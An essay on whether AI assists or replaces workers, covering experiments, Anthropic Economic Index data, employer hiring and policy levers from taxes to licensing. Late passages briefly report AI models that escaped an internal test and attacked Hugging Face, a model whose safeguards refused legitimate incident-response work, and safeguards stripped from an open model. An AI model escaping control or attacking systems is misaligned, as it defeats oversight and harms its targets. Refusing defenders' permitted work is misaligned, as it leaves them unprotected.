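Developers can train a model to ask before assuming and to stop before deciding, unless it is instructed otherwise. Such a default constrains firms much less than a missing capability would, but it still affects everyone who uses the product as it comes. A firm that wants something else has to notice the default, write instructions or extra software, and check that the result is reliable. That may be enough trouble for a small business to leave a person in charge for a few more years, but a company with thousands of clerks would recover the cost quickly.

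Developers also have a commercial reason to offer such a default when users choose their own assistant. Most programmers in Ellis and colleagues' study preferred the assistant that interfered less with their decisions, but their employers might have preferred the one that required fewer programmers.

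## Who decides in practice whether AI assists or automates?

The same model can help a clerk or replace her, so the outcome must depend at least partly on something other than the model. One way to identify it is to keep the model fixed and change its standing instructions, the product around it or the person using it.

### One model, two tutors

In *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. The pupils practised mathematics in class and then took an exam on the same material without help. The researchers randomly assigned each class to one of three conditions. Some classes practised with only their notes and textbooks. Others also had a GPT-4 chat window that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The rest had GPT-4 with a longer set of standing instructions to give hints but withhold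 the answer. These instructions also contained the solution to each problem and teachers' advice on common mistakes.

| | Practice score, compared with textbook only | Exam score, compared with textbook only |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor instructions | 127% higher | No significant difference |

Pupils who used the ordinary chat often just asked for the answer. The tutor instructions largely prevented the harm to learning, and adding them didn't require retraining the model. *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration*, a paper about training mathematics teachers, cites this result and recommends steering pupils' conversations with AI towards reasoning.

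The hints may not fully explain the higher practice scores, because only the tutor version had the correct solutions. The tutor version also didn't teach pupils measurably more than a textbook did. A pupil who wanted answers could still get them from ordinary ChatGPT at home.

Other research on education also suggests that the choice of model matters less than one might expect. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* pools results from many studies and reports no significant difference in learning between versions of ChatGPT or between competing products. The paper's explanation is that coursework seldom requires more than the older models could do. That explanation wouldn't apply to jobs where a better model can finish work that an older one couldn't.

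### Programmers who asked and programmers who delegated

Users of the same product can also get very different results. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete short tasks with a software library they didn't know, then tested their understanding without AI. They gave a randomly chosen group an AI assistant that could write the code. That group averaged 50% on the test, against 67% for the others. As *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) notes, the group with AI wasn't significantly faster either.

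Shen and Tamkin then looked at how people had used the assistant. Programmers who relied on it to write or repair their code averaged less than 40%. Those who asked it about concepts, or had it explain the code it wrote, averaged 65% or more, about the same as people without AI. However, the researchers hadn't told anyone how to use the assistant, so the people who asked for explanations may have been more interested in learning. Each group was also small.

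These results matter for employment because a programmer who doesn't understand the library can't check the model's code. She then adds little to what the model produces alone, so her employer has less reason to keep her. Delegating may therefore make her easier to replace, although a deadline may leave her little choice.

### How Anthropic counts automation

The Anthropic Economic Index covers far more people than these experiments, but its researchers can't assign them to different conditions. A Claude-based system reads a sample of conversations and sorts each into one of five types, so the researchers see totals instead of individual conversations.

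| Type | What the user does | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Hands over a whole task, such as translating a document | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Hands over a task and reports back, for example by pasting in an error message | Automation |
| Task iteration | Works on something together with Claude | Augmentation |
| Learning | Asks for knowledge or an explanation | Augmentation |
| Validation | Asks Claude to check the user's own work | Augmentation |

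The first edition, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), classified 57% of conversations on Claude.ai, the company's chat product, as augmentation and 43% as automation. By August 2025 the two shares were nearly equal. Augmentation then rose to 52% in November 2025 and 53% in February 2026, according to the trade publication PPC Land.

Businesses that connect their own software to Claude through the application programming interface (API) mostly use it for automation. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) classed 77% of these exchanges as automation and only 12% as augmentation. Automation was more common than augmentation for 97% of occupational tasks in the API, but for only 47% in chat. The API suits automation because a firm's software can supply the background, collect the answer and pass it on without anyone reading it.

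Firms that want to automate choose the API and use it for different work, so comparing it with chat doesn't isolate the product's effect. For a closer comparison in the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) compared its chat and office products with Claude Code, a tool that can edit files and run programs. It rated how much each conversation left to Claude's judgement on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code for 26 of 31 kinds of output, and 0.37 points more on average. About two-thirds of this difference arose because people delegated more when producing the same kind of output. For example, the median conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds in the chat and office products, but a single prompt in Claude Code.

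Claude Code also runs more often on Anthropic's strongest models, which could have explained the difference. But among conversations that used Sonnet, a mid-range model, the gap was still 0.26 points, about 70% of its overall size. Anthropic concluded that the product probably matters more than the model. But users chose the product themselves, so part of the apparent effect of design is probably a difference between people who want to delegate and people who don't.

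### What a conversation can't show about a job

An automated conversation doesn't necessarily replace anyone. In February 2026, 42% of Claude.ai conversations were personal, according to Anthropic (2026). Someone who asks for a complaint letter to their landlord probably wouldn't have paid a lawyer to write it. Augmentation, meanwhile, can reduce employment if customers don't buy much more when the price falls, as in the example of the twenty workers.

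The classification also misses what happens after Claude answers. The first edition warned that users might edit a reply outside the chat window, so some conversations counted as automation may be augmentation. This is also a problem for API data, since a request for a draft looks the same whether or not someone checks the result.

Work can also move between products without changing the published chat figures. For example, people might do 2,000 tasks in chat, of which 53% count as augmentation. If 500 tasks with the same mix move to the API, where only 12% count as augmentation, the chat figure stays at 53%, but the share across both products falls to 43%. Programming has been moving from chat to the API. Yet Anthropic reports a sharp fall in automation in its API data between November and February. That may not mean people delegated less, because Claude Code breaks a programming job into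 many small requests, and the Index classifies each one separately.

The Anthropic Economic Index covers only Claude, whose users are unusually likely to be programmers. Peter McCrory, an Anthropic economist, told Fortune (2025) that the September 2025 edition wasn't meant to draw conclusions about AI's future effect on the labour market.

### Suggested replies and delegated code

In *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, Quispe and Xu (2026) divide AI tools into two generations by who carries out the work. The first generation suggests text that a person must read, adapt and use. The second can open files, run commands and fix its own errors while the person gives instructions and checks the result.

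The best-known field study of the first generation is *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025). A large software company gradually introduced an assistant for about 5,000 customer-support agents, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those who didn't yet. The assistant suggested replies during live chats, and the agent could use, edit or ignore them. Agents with the assistant resolved 14 to 15% more problems per hour on average, and novices about 34% more. The most skilled agents gained little.

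Unlike the pupils who used ordinary GPT-4, these agents seem to have learned from the tool. When it broke down, those who had been using it still worked faster than before they got it. They may have learned more because they had to read each suggestion and decide whether it suited the customer. The company had also trained the assistant on past chats to suggest what its best agents tended to say, but it didn't pay those agents extra for this.

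The study measured productivity, not employment. If the number of customer problems stayed the same, a firm whose agents became 15% more productive would need about 13% fewer of them. It could also use the extra capacity to answer customers faster or help with problems they used to handle themselves. The assistant's design kept a person in every conversation, but it couldn't determine how many people the firm employed.

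Quispe and Xu studied the second generation by following 5,346 programmers over 28 months on GitHub, a site where people share and develop software. They dated each programmer's adoption of Claude Code from the first change that named Claude as a co-author, and compared early adopters with later ones. Before adoption, the programmers worked in an average of 0.9 programming languages a month. In the month they adopted Claude Code, the number rose by 2.5, and 1.2 of the languages were ones they had not used before in the data. Programmers who had used only a few languages took up two to three times as many new ones as equally active programmers with broader experience.

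When the researchers excluded every change that Claude co-authored, about two-thirds of the increase remained, so it wasn't just code that Claude had written. But programmers choose when to adopt a tool. Someone who needs to write a program in an unfamiliar language may install Claude Code for that reason, and would have used the new language anyway. Quispe and Xu therefore describe their results as associations rather than settled causal effects.

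If the effect is real, delegation expanded what these programmers could produce. The Index would count a request to write a whole program in an unfamiliar language as automation, even though the request lets the programmer take on work she couldn't have done alone. She may also no longer need to hire a specialist in that language, so the same session could augment one worker and replace another. Quispe and Xu assume that delegated work is worthless unless the programmer can specify and check it, which becomes less realistic as agents get better at checking their own work.

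### What employers did with the savings

Once a tool saves time, the employer usually decides whether to use that time for more output, lower costs or shorter hours. For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), economists conducted 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. In *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*, Neely (2026) reports that two-thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI, while only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. Most of the reductions in hiring came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed, and about a third came from not replacing people who left.

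One company introduced an AI agent to check documents against its approval rules, then cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90%. Another decided it could do without junior analysts because its executives could use AI to query the company's databases themselves. By the usual definition, AI augments these executives because they still do the task and do it better, even though it also removes the need for junior analysts.

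Few of the benefits went directly to employees. Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, reports that 55% of the uses with a clear benefit raised the company's output, 19% cut its costs and 7% directly helped employees. Some workers responded by hiding their gains. One executive found that employees wouldn't admit AI saved them ten hours a week, because they wanted to spend that time walking their dogs.

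Other employers reorganised work to preserve training. Some law firms now have junior and senior lawyers review AI drafts together, so that the juniors still develop judgement. Claude can write a first draft for any of these firms, and each firm decides what its juniors do next. These accounts come from companies that a vendor chose to interview, so, as Neely points out, they are weak evidence of how common each response is.

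Some employers have gone much further than slowing their hiring. Fortune (2026) reports that the payments company Block cut nearly half its workforce in February 2026 and cited AI as a reason. That doesn't prove that AI could do those jobs, since a company cutting costs for other reasons may find AI a convenient explanation. But the companies that only slowed their hiring had access to similar tools, so technology alone can't explain the difference.

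### Young workers and missing office jobs

If companies respond to AI mainly by hiring less, the effects should appear first among people looking for their first job. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records to compare workers by age and by their occupation's exposure to AI. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to others since companies began to adopt AI widely. Employment of more experienced workers in the same occupations had not fallen similarly.

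The researchers also used the Economic Index to separate occupations where people mostly use Claude for automation from those where they mostly use it for augmentation. The declines were concentrated in the automation group. This suggests that the Index's labels carry some information about jobs, despite their limits. But automated use is common in software and customer service, and young people in those fields may have struggled for other reasons too.

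In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Anthropic economists Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) measured how much of each occupation's work a model could do in theory and how much people actually do with Claude. As TechInformed reports, they found no systematic increase in unemployment in the most exposed occupations since the release of ChatGPT. But they found tentative evidence of slower hiring at ages 22 to 25. Both can be true because someone who fails to get a first job in programming may take another job, stay in education or stop looking, and so never count as an unemployed programmer.

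Critics also point out that graduates' problems began before AI. Cline and Kaymak of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland found that graduates' advantage over people with only a high school education had been shrinking for decades (summarised in All4Ed, 2026). The unemployment gap between the two groups is now the smallest since the late 1970s, mainly because graduates have become slower to find jobs. This is a good reason not to blame AI for all of graduates' problems, but it doesn't explain why young workers did worse in exposed occupations than in others. *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* (Palmer, 2026) reports new data showing that some graduates, especially in computer science, face a job market as bad as in a major recession.

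In November 2026, Sigelman's Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, published a broader estimate. They extended the 2005–2019 growth trend in American white-collar employment to the present. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that the trend would give about 33.4 million such jobs, but there are only 31.9 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say employers never hired the missing workers, rather than laying them off.

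The estimate assumes that white-collar jobs would have kept growing at their old rate. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. The timing supports their caution. In late 2023, months after the decline began, the best AI model could solve only 1.96% of the problems on SWE-bench, a test based on real software repairs. AI could write text and answer simple questions by then, but it couldn't have replaced many programmers.

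In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of all job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while it hardly changed in the economy as a whole. The Burning Glass Institute describes AI as making it harder to start an office career while creating new ways to move between jobs for those who can access them.

AI probably has reduced hiring of young people in some office jobs, but nobody has shown that it accounts for most of the 1.5 million missing jobs. Even a precise estimate of AI's effect wouldn't separate the model's part in it from the employers'. Separating them would require comparing similar firms that adopted the same model under different staffing rules.

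### Do better models mean more automation?

The history of coding agents suggests that model capability limits what product designers and employers can choose. In 2023, open-source projects such as AutoGPT already let people delegate work to chat models by connecting them to files and running them in a loop, but the models seldom completed the work. By May 2025, the best model solved more than 70% of a checked set of SWE-bench problems. Models were now good enough for delegation to be useful, and companies had begun selling agents that made it convenient for ordinary programmers.

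In chat, augmentation's share fell during 2025 and then rose slightly, although models improved greatly throughout. People who had used Claude for at least six months were more likely than newcomers to work with it step by step, and less likely to hand over a whole task. They may have learned that this gets better results, or people who already preferred working this way may have been more likely to keep using Claude. Either way, access to a better model doesn't always lead people to delegate more.

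Better models make more automation possible, and the pressure to automate is strongest where a firm can connect the model to its own systems. As mistakes become rarer, paying someone to check every answer becomes harder to justify, and as agents produce more, checking everything becomes impractical. Anthropic's employees already face this problem. By August 2026, AI agents there worked six hours for every hour that an employee worked, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). If reviewing each hour of an agent's work took ten minutes, it would fill an employee's whole working day. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of delays in Claude sessions at the company occur because an agent is waiting for a person.

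A product that stops and asks for approval can slow this down. But if people cause most of the delays, a firm saves time whenever it lets the agent continue without them. Product design therefore probably most influences individuals and small firms that accept the default settings. Large employers can change the settings and also decide whom to hire, so they have more influence than anyone else over whether people lose jobs because of a given model. Workers can choose how they use a tool, and so how much they learn from it, but they have much less say over how many people their firm employs.

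Anthropic is an unusual case because it controls the model, the products and its own hiring. As its use of agents grew, juniors made up a smaller share of its technical hires. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), summarising a Guardian article, reports that this share has fallen from nearly 30% to 9% since March 2025. Outside researchers questioned the company's motives for publishing this shortly before selling stock to the public. The fall also doesn't show that Anthropic hired fewer juniors, since a growing company can hire more of them while their share falls. But if the account is right, Anthropic's hiring shifted away from juniors even though nobody outside the company decided how it used Claude. It could have kept the juniors' share constant and trained them to supervise agents, but its hiring managers increasingly looked for autonomy and judgement,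 which people usually develop on the job.

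## What can still be steered once a general model exists?

Employers decide how to use AI, but others can influence those decisions by changing prices, laws and contracts. Acemoglu and colleagues propose nine ways for governments to favour pro-worker AI, none of which requires anyone to choose a model's capabilities. AI companies can also influence how employers use AI, for example through usage terms and prices. How well any of these measures works depends largely on whether a firm can escape it by switching to another model.

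### Access rules and usage terms

A developer decides who may use its model and for what. It can write conditions into its terms, vet its customers and enforce some rules automatically, as Anthropic does when Fable 5's classifiers pass a request to a weaker model. A developer that wanted to protect jobs could require customers to have a person approve the model's replies before sending them to the public.

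Such a condition would be hard to enforce. The developer sees its customers' requests but not how they use the answers, so it would have to audit customers or take their word. The condition would also require customers to give up savings that a competing developer would let them keep.

Governments can restrict access more forcefully, even stopping a finished model from reaching customers. In June 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to block the distribution of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after receiving reports of a way around Fable 5's cyber safeguards (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). It also asked OpenAI to restrict the release of a new model until the company could offer assurances about its safeguards. But these actions were about security, and a government that blocked a model to protect jobs would also take it away from the workers the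 model helps.

### Product design and pricing

The company that builds a product around a model chooses what the product does and who it is for. Acemoglu and colleagues describe a Chinese delivery platform whose couriers have to phone customers to get into locked buildings. Couriers with hearing impairments completed fewer orders and got more bad reviews than others with similar experience. In 2024, the platform added a chatbot that turns the courier's text into speech and the customer's speech into text. The gap in reviews closed, and these couriers, who tend to work longer hours and stay in the job longer, then did better than the rest. A call centre could use the same speech technology to replace staff, so the benefit to the couriers came from the product's design.

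Design has less influence over what an employer does with the time a product saves. The US Patent and Trademark Office gave its examiners AI tools that find earlier inventions similar to the one in an application. By June 2024, almost 80% of examiners had used at least one of them. Acemoglu and colleagues tentatively call the tools pro-worker, because examiners could use the time they save for deeper comparisons. But they add that if the office only wants the same examinations done faster, the tools may only save labour.

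A developer could also charge more for automation. In the earlier clerk example, once only 2% of drafts are wrong, the firm saves $0.60 a draft by dropping her $1 check and accepting $0.40 in mistakes. A surcharge of $0.60 on every reply sent without approval would cancel the saving. The firm could avoid the surcharge by paying somebody to click "approve" without reading, or by switching to a supplier that doesn't impose one.

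### Taxes on labour and capital

Legislatures can change the relative cost of people and machines for every firm at once. Acemoglu and colleagues want the tax system to treat an extra dollar spent on hiring or training people like one spent on equipment or software.

Suppose a person can do a task for $100 and software can do it for $110, before tax. If the tax is 25% on labour and 5% on software, the person costs the firm $125 and the software costs $115.50. The firm automates the task even though this uses more resources. If both rates are 15%, the person costs $115 and the software $126.50, so the firm keeps the person.

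AEI's *The Mirage of Pro-Worker AI via Public Policy* (2026) objects that technology's effects on jobs come from millions of decisions by businesses and entrepreneurs, not from a plan designed in Washington. This is a good objection to officials choosing among technologies, but a weaker one to changing tax rates, which work through those same decisions and don't require anyone to judge which technologies are pro-worker.

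Equal taxes only change close decisions, though. If the software's cost in the example falls from $110 to $20, the firm will automate at any equal tax rate. A government could tax automation more heavily than labour, but that would discourage some automation that makes the economy much more productive.

### Public research, prizes and procurement

Governments also influence technology by paying for it. In the United States, government insurance programmes paid about $2.1 trillion of the $4.9 trillion spent on health care in 2023, and public money covers 92% of school spending. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore recommend starting with these two sectors. Governments could set goals for AI that supports nurses and teachers, buy tools that meet them, and adjust what public insurance pays when a nurse practitioner uses AI to help treat patients. If public insurance paid for that visit but not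 for a consultation with AI alone, a clinic would have a reason to keep the nurse practitioner whichever AI model it used.

Acemoglu and colleagues' best evidence that this can work comes from electronic health records. In 2009, Congress created financial incentives and penalties to get hospitals to adopt them, and the share of hospitals with such records rose from about 10% to nearly all in less than a decade. But it is easy to check whether a hospital has electronic records, and much harder to check whether an AI tool has made its nurses' skills more valuable. If the target is badly written, the government could pay for tools that are called assistants but don't make workers' skills more valuable. Acemoglu and colleagues say that governments lack the expertise for this work and propose a federal AI division to advise other agencies.

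Research grants could pay for work that companies neglect, such as how to design AI that improves people's decisions. Some combinations of people and AI do better than either alone, while others do worse. The US government spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024, which Acemoglu and colleagues consider enough to make a difference. But they acknowledge that industry hired close to 70% of new American AI PhDs in 2020, up from 21% in 2004, so many of the people who could do this research are employed by companies.

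A government could offer a prize for whichever design works best, instead of writing a detailed specification and paying one supplier to meet it. A prize preserves competition, but most entrants will fail. Acemoglu and colleagues note that China tolerates many such failures among firms it subsidises, but they aren't sure that would be politically acceptable in the United States.

They also recommend stricter antitrust enforcement. Start-ups tend to build what the dominant AI companies will buy, and those companies make money from automation and advertising. Breaking this pattern would give makers of other products a better chance. But it could also speed up automation, because more companies would be competing to sell it. Amodei has said that a competitive company has to serve customers who want to cut staff.

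### Worker voice and rights over work data

Workers can influence how their employer uses AI if a contract or the law gives them a say. A union can bargain over staffing, retraining or who checks the output. Acemoglu and colleagues also want safety rules to limit untested AI and intrusive monitoring. They describe a large call-centre contractor in Colombia that watches employees through cameras in their homes. Its software marks people as idle if they don't touch the keyboard or mouse for a set time, and sends managers screenshots of anyone eating at their desk.

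Giving unions a say over pay and conditions but not technology might backfire. The same paper suggests that managers in conflict with a union may automate to depend less on its members. An agreement that raises wages but leaves the choice of technology to management would strengthen that motive, so unions have reason to bargain over the adoption of technology too.

Rights over work data would give workers a different kind of leverage. When clerks correct a model's drafts, their corrections can train the system that replaces them. A right to refuse this use or demand payment for it would let them bargain. Acemoglu and colleagues call the current practice "expertise theft" and compare it to the years when people freely copied music online because the law hadn't caught up. They propose legal ownership of workers' capabilities and creative output, but don't work out how it would apply to a clerk's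 corrections.

Individual consent protects workers poorly unless they can bargain together across firms, because a developer doesn't need everybody's records. In the earlier example, 200 clerks produced 1.1 million corrections a year. If the clerks at a thousand firms refused to share their records and those at one firm agreed, the developer could train a model on that firm's records and sell it to the other thousand. Payment would work somewhat better, because at least the people who supplied the records would gain from them.

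### Occupational licensing

In many occupations, only a licensed person may legally perform certain acts. In the United States, states write most of these rules. The rules apply no matter what software the licence holder uses, so a firm can't avoid them by changing models. This makes licensing one of the strongest controls on automation.

Acemoglu and colleagues want to loosen licensing. They argue that better tools will let nurse practitioners do more of what doctors do, and paralegals more of what lawyers do, if the established professions don't block them. The American Medical Association has resisted wider powers for nurse practitioners for decades. Research generally finds that licensing limits competition and raises prices, and that its effects on quality are mixed at best. But letting software do licensed work is different from letting people with less training do it.

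Utah is trying the second. In October 2026, it approved a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health writes new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The company says this is a first for the United States. The service starts at $4.99 a month, and the AI may choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Physician review becomes less strict as the number of patients grows.

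| Patients | What the physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 101st to 500th | Reviews the decisions afterwards |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample |

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) is the legal document between that office, the state's licensing division and Nolla's parent company. It lasts twelve months from the launch and relaxes the rules only for the service the company described in its proposal. All other laws still apply, and patients who suffer physical harm can still seek compensation under them. The agreement explicitly states that it isn't an endorsement.

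The AI can keep its other medical knowledge under this arrangement because it has no authority to prescribe stronger drugs, whatever it may know about them. The same AI also moves from assisting a doctor to mostly working without one after a set number of patients. Utah could have kept it as an assistant by requiring a doctor to approve every prescription indefinitely, but the state accepted a schedule that leads to automation.

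The schedule is good at catching common mistakes but can miss rare ones. If 1% of prescriptions were wrong and the physician recognised every error, the physician would have a 63% chance of finding at least one among the first 100 patients and a more than 99% chance among the first 500. If only one in 1,000 were wrong, the physician would have a 61% chance of finding none in 500. Limiting the AI to skin treatments makes a rare mistake less likely to do serious harm.

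Utah approved two other pilots at the same time, one for prescription refills and one for pelvic floor therapy care plans (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). Outside evaluators will assess the programme (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026). It is too early to know how well any of the pilots work.

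Licensing can't do much for most office workers. An American accountant needs a licence to sign an audit, but anyone may keep a firm's books. A state could license bookkeepers too, but their customers would then pay more even where AI was no threat. Professions can also use licensing rules to protect their own incomes, so a law that keeps a person in charge may do nothing for patients or clients.

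### When a firm can switch models

Developers' tools for steering AI's economic effects work only while customers have no better alternative. A firm will switch if another model is good enough and cheap enough, and as prices fall, more models meet both conditions.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises Epoch AI's research on the falling cost of AI. The researchers worked out the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games at different times over three years. It fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

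At that rate, work that costs $1 today will cost about 8 cents in a year and 0.6 cents in two. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of five- to tenfold a year, but even a fivefold annual fall would cut the cost to 4 cents in two years. A surcharge that seems small today would soon be many times the cost of running a rival model.

The cost of replacing a worker with AI probably falls more slowly than the cost of reaching a given benchmark score. A firm also has to connect the model to its systems, check the results and pay for mistakes, and benchmarks measure none of this. Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. They also found that the cost of reaching a given score falls by 66% a quarter when models first reach it, but by 32% a quarter two years later.

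Cheaper AI doesn't automatically favour the alternatives to the leading developers. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, points out that the leading companies' models are getting cheaper too, which makes open-weight models less of a threat to them. Lower prices help those companies keep customers who care about price, but not those who leave because the model refused to do something.

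Such a customer doesn't have to accept much worse performance. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reports that people in the industry widely see open models as three to six months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* estimates that even the open models that run on a single consumer graphics card are at most about a year behind. Chinese open models account for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, according to Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face CEO*.

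In November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published a joint report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. According to Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026), the report says that companies adopt these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and work well. The chairmen's concern is security, but some of their examples involve the kind of office work that people expect AI to automate. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. They help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. The same article says that the company behind the programming tool Cursor built its main model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot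 AI, and that this became public only when an outside developer identified the Moonshot model.

Switching models can still be slow. DoorDash, the food delivery company, had deployed 25 families of Chinese models. It told the committees that it could switch away from most of them almost immediately, but that replacing one that was embedded in a larger system would take about six months. A developer's defaults therefore probably last longest in products that a firm has built deeply into its operations.

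Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers anything. Free models are a problem for taxes as well as for the developers' competitors. A tax on buying software raises nothing from a free download, so a government would have to tax the computers that run the model or lower the tax on wages. The committees say that spending figures also show little about how widely firms use such models. Officials would need to know this to judge whether a tax was working.

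Restrictions on access can lose their effect within months. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), an American AI developer reported in September that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had withheld from the public five months earlier. The committee says that a few thousand dollars of computing is enough to strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model.

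In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent attacked Hugging Face's systems with tens of thousands of actions. The company's security team first tried to use a leading American model to help analyse the attack, but the model's safeguards blocked the work. Hugging Face wrote that such models "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team switched to GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and used it to detect the attack and understand its scope.

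Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that open models let his team work "without asking anyone's permission". His business depends on open models, so he has a commercial interest in saying this. But his account is plausible, because a request to examine attack code looks much the same whether it comes from an attacker or a defender. A week later, Perrigo reported that the attackers were OpenAI models that had escaped from an internal test.

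Hugging Face isn't a typical customer, because it had an urgent need and staff who could run their own model. A small accountancy firm would find it harder to switch models. But a software supplier could switch once for thousands of such firms, and it would have a reason to if its current model refused to automate bookkeeping.

| Means | Who holds it | What happens when a firm switches models |
|---|---|---|
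| Access rules and terms | Developer | The old rules no longer apply, and a downloaded model may have few of its own |
| Product design and pricing | Company that sells the product | The firm escapes them once it has rebuilt its systems |
| Taxes on labour and capital | Legislature | Taxes on wages and computers still apply, but a free model may escape a tax on software |
| Research and prizes | Government | The firm can ignore the results unless they are useful to it |
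| Procurement | Government | Conditions still apply to whatever the government pays for |
| Worker voice | Unions and legislatures | An agreement about staffing still binds the employer |
| Rights over work data | Workers and legislatures | The new model may have learned from workers elsewhere |
| Occupational licensing | States | The law still applies |

Switching to another model or product mainly weakens measures that target a particular one. Rules about what an employer or a professional may do are more durable because they apply whichever model is used.

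The chairmen want to use procurement to counter the switch itself, by keeping Chinese-developed models out of federal contract work. They also call for American open-weight models that can compete with the Chinese ones. The American models might ease the security problem, but they would give employers just as much freedom from a developer's terms.

### Does competition make full automation inevitable?

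Even a law that covers every model applies in only one country, so firms elsewhere can still automate and sell for less. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) use this to argue against steering of any kind. They run Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy. They call the choice between AI that assists people and AI that replaces them false because, they argue, somebody will build AI that replaces people whatever anyone else decides.

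One essay concludes from the history of invention that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever people choose. In 1886, two people who didn't know of each other both discovered the modern process for making aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. After more than 10,000 years apart, the Spanish and the Aztecs both had irrigation, money, standing armies and cities laid out in grids.

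The essay then compares a better vacuum cleaner, which still needs a person in each room, with a thousand robots that can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. Companies and countries that automate fully will therefore outcompete those that don't, and AI will assist people only until it is good enough to replace them.

This argument rests on markets, not on how developers make models. The essay's examples include the telephone and the jet engine, which engineers designed in detail. If programmers could write an AI line by line and leave out any ability they chose, a company that left out the ability to work alone would still lose customers to one that included it. The essay assumes that a developer could build either kind. It reaches a conclusion close to Clark's without relying on his point that nobody specifies a model's capabilities.

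The obvious counterexamples are technologies that people have held back, such as nuclear power. The essay says nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal, gas and other sources work about as well for nearly the same cost. Nuclear weapons had no such substitute, so many countries built them despite efforts to stop them.

That rule is reasonable, but it makes the future of AI less certain than the essay claims. It implies that a society could choose a person with an AI tool over an AI that works alone, where the person and tool are nearly as good and as cheap. In the example of the clerk, the difference was $0.60 a letter, which a tax or a staffing rule could plausibly overcome. If automation eventually costs a hundredth as much as employing her, holding it back will be far harder. How inevitable automation is therefore depends on the task and the price, and falling costs strengthen Mechanize's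 argument.

The weapons example is also weaker than it looks. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, though many more could have built them, and South Africa dismantled its own. Treaties and alliances evidently limited even a technology that gives an overwhelming military advantage, although they didn't eliminate it.

The essay accepts that human cloning appears to be a real counterexample, but argues that cloning would take decades, if not centuries, to give anyone a competitive advantage, so one generation of restraint proves little. This is fair, since hardly anyone has had much to gain from breaking the ban. An employer that automates, by contrast, can save money within the year, so the ban on cloning isn't good evidence that a ban on automation would hold.

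Luke Drago, who co-founded a company that builds AI for individual users, replied to Mechanize in *Technocalvinism*. He calls Mechanize's position unfalsifiable because its defenders can say that any technology people held back offered no decisive advantage. He is right about how Mechanize's essay handles its examples, but the idea can be tested. Researchers could measure how much firms would save by automating a task, predict which restrictions will fail, and then see whether they do.

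His historical examples count against the strictest version of the claim. The essay lists the wheel among the inventions that civilisations all arrived at independently, but Mesoamericans put wheels on toys and never built carts, even though they had good roads. He also argues that governments and donors have deliberately brought technologies forward. Subsidies sustained renewable energy until it could compete with fossil fuels, and the space race produced a moon landing that no market would have paid for.

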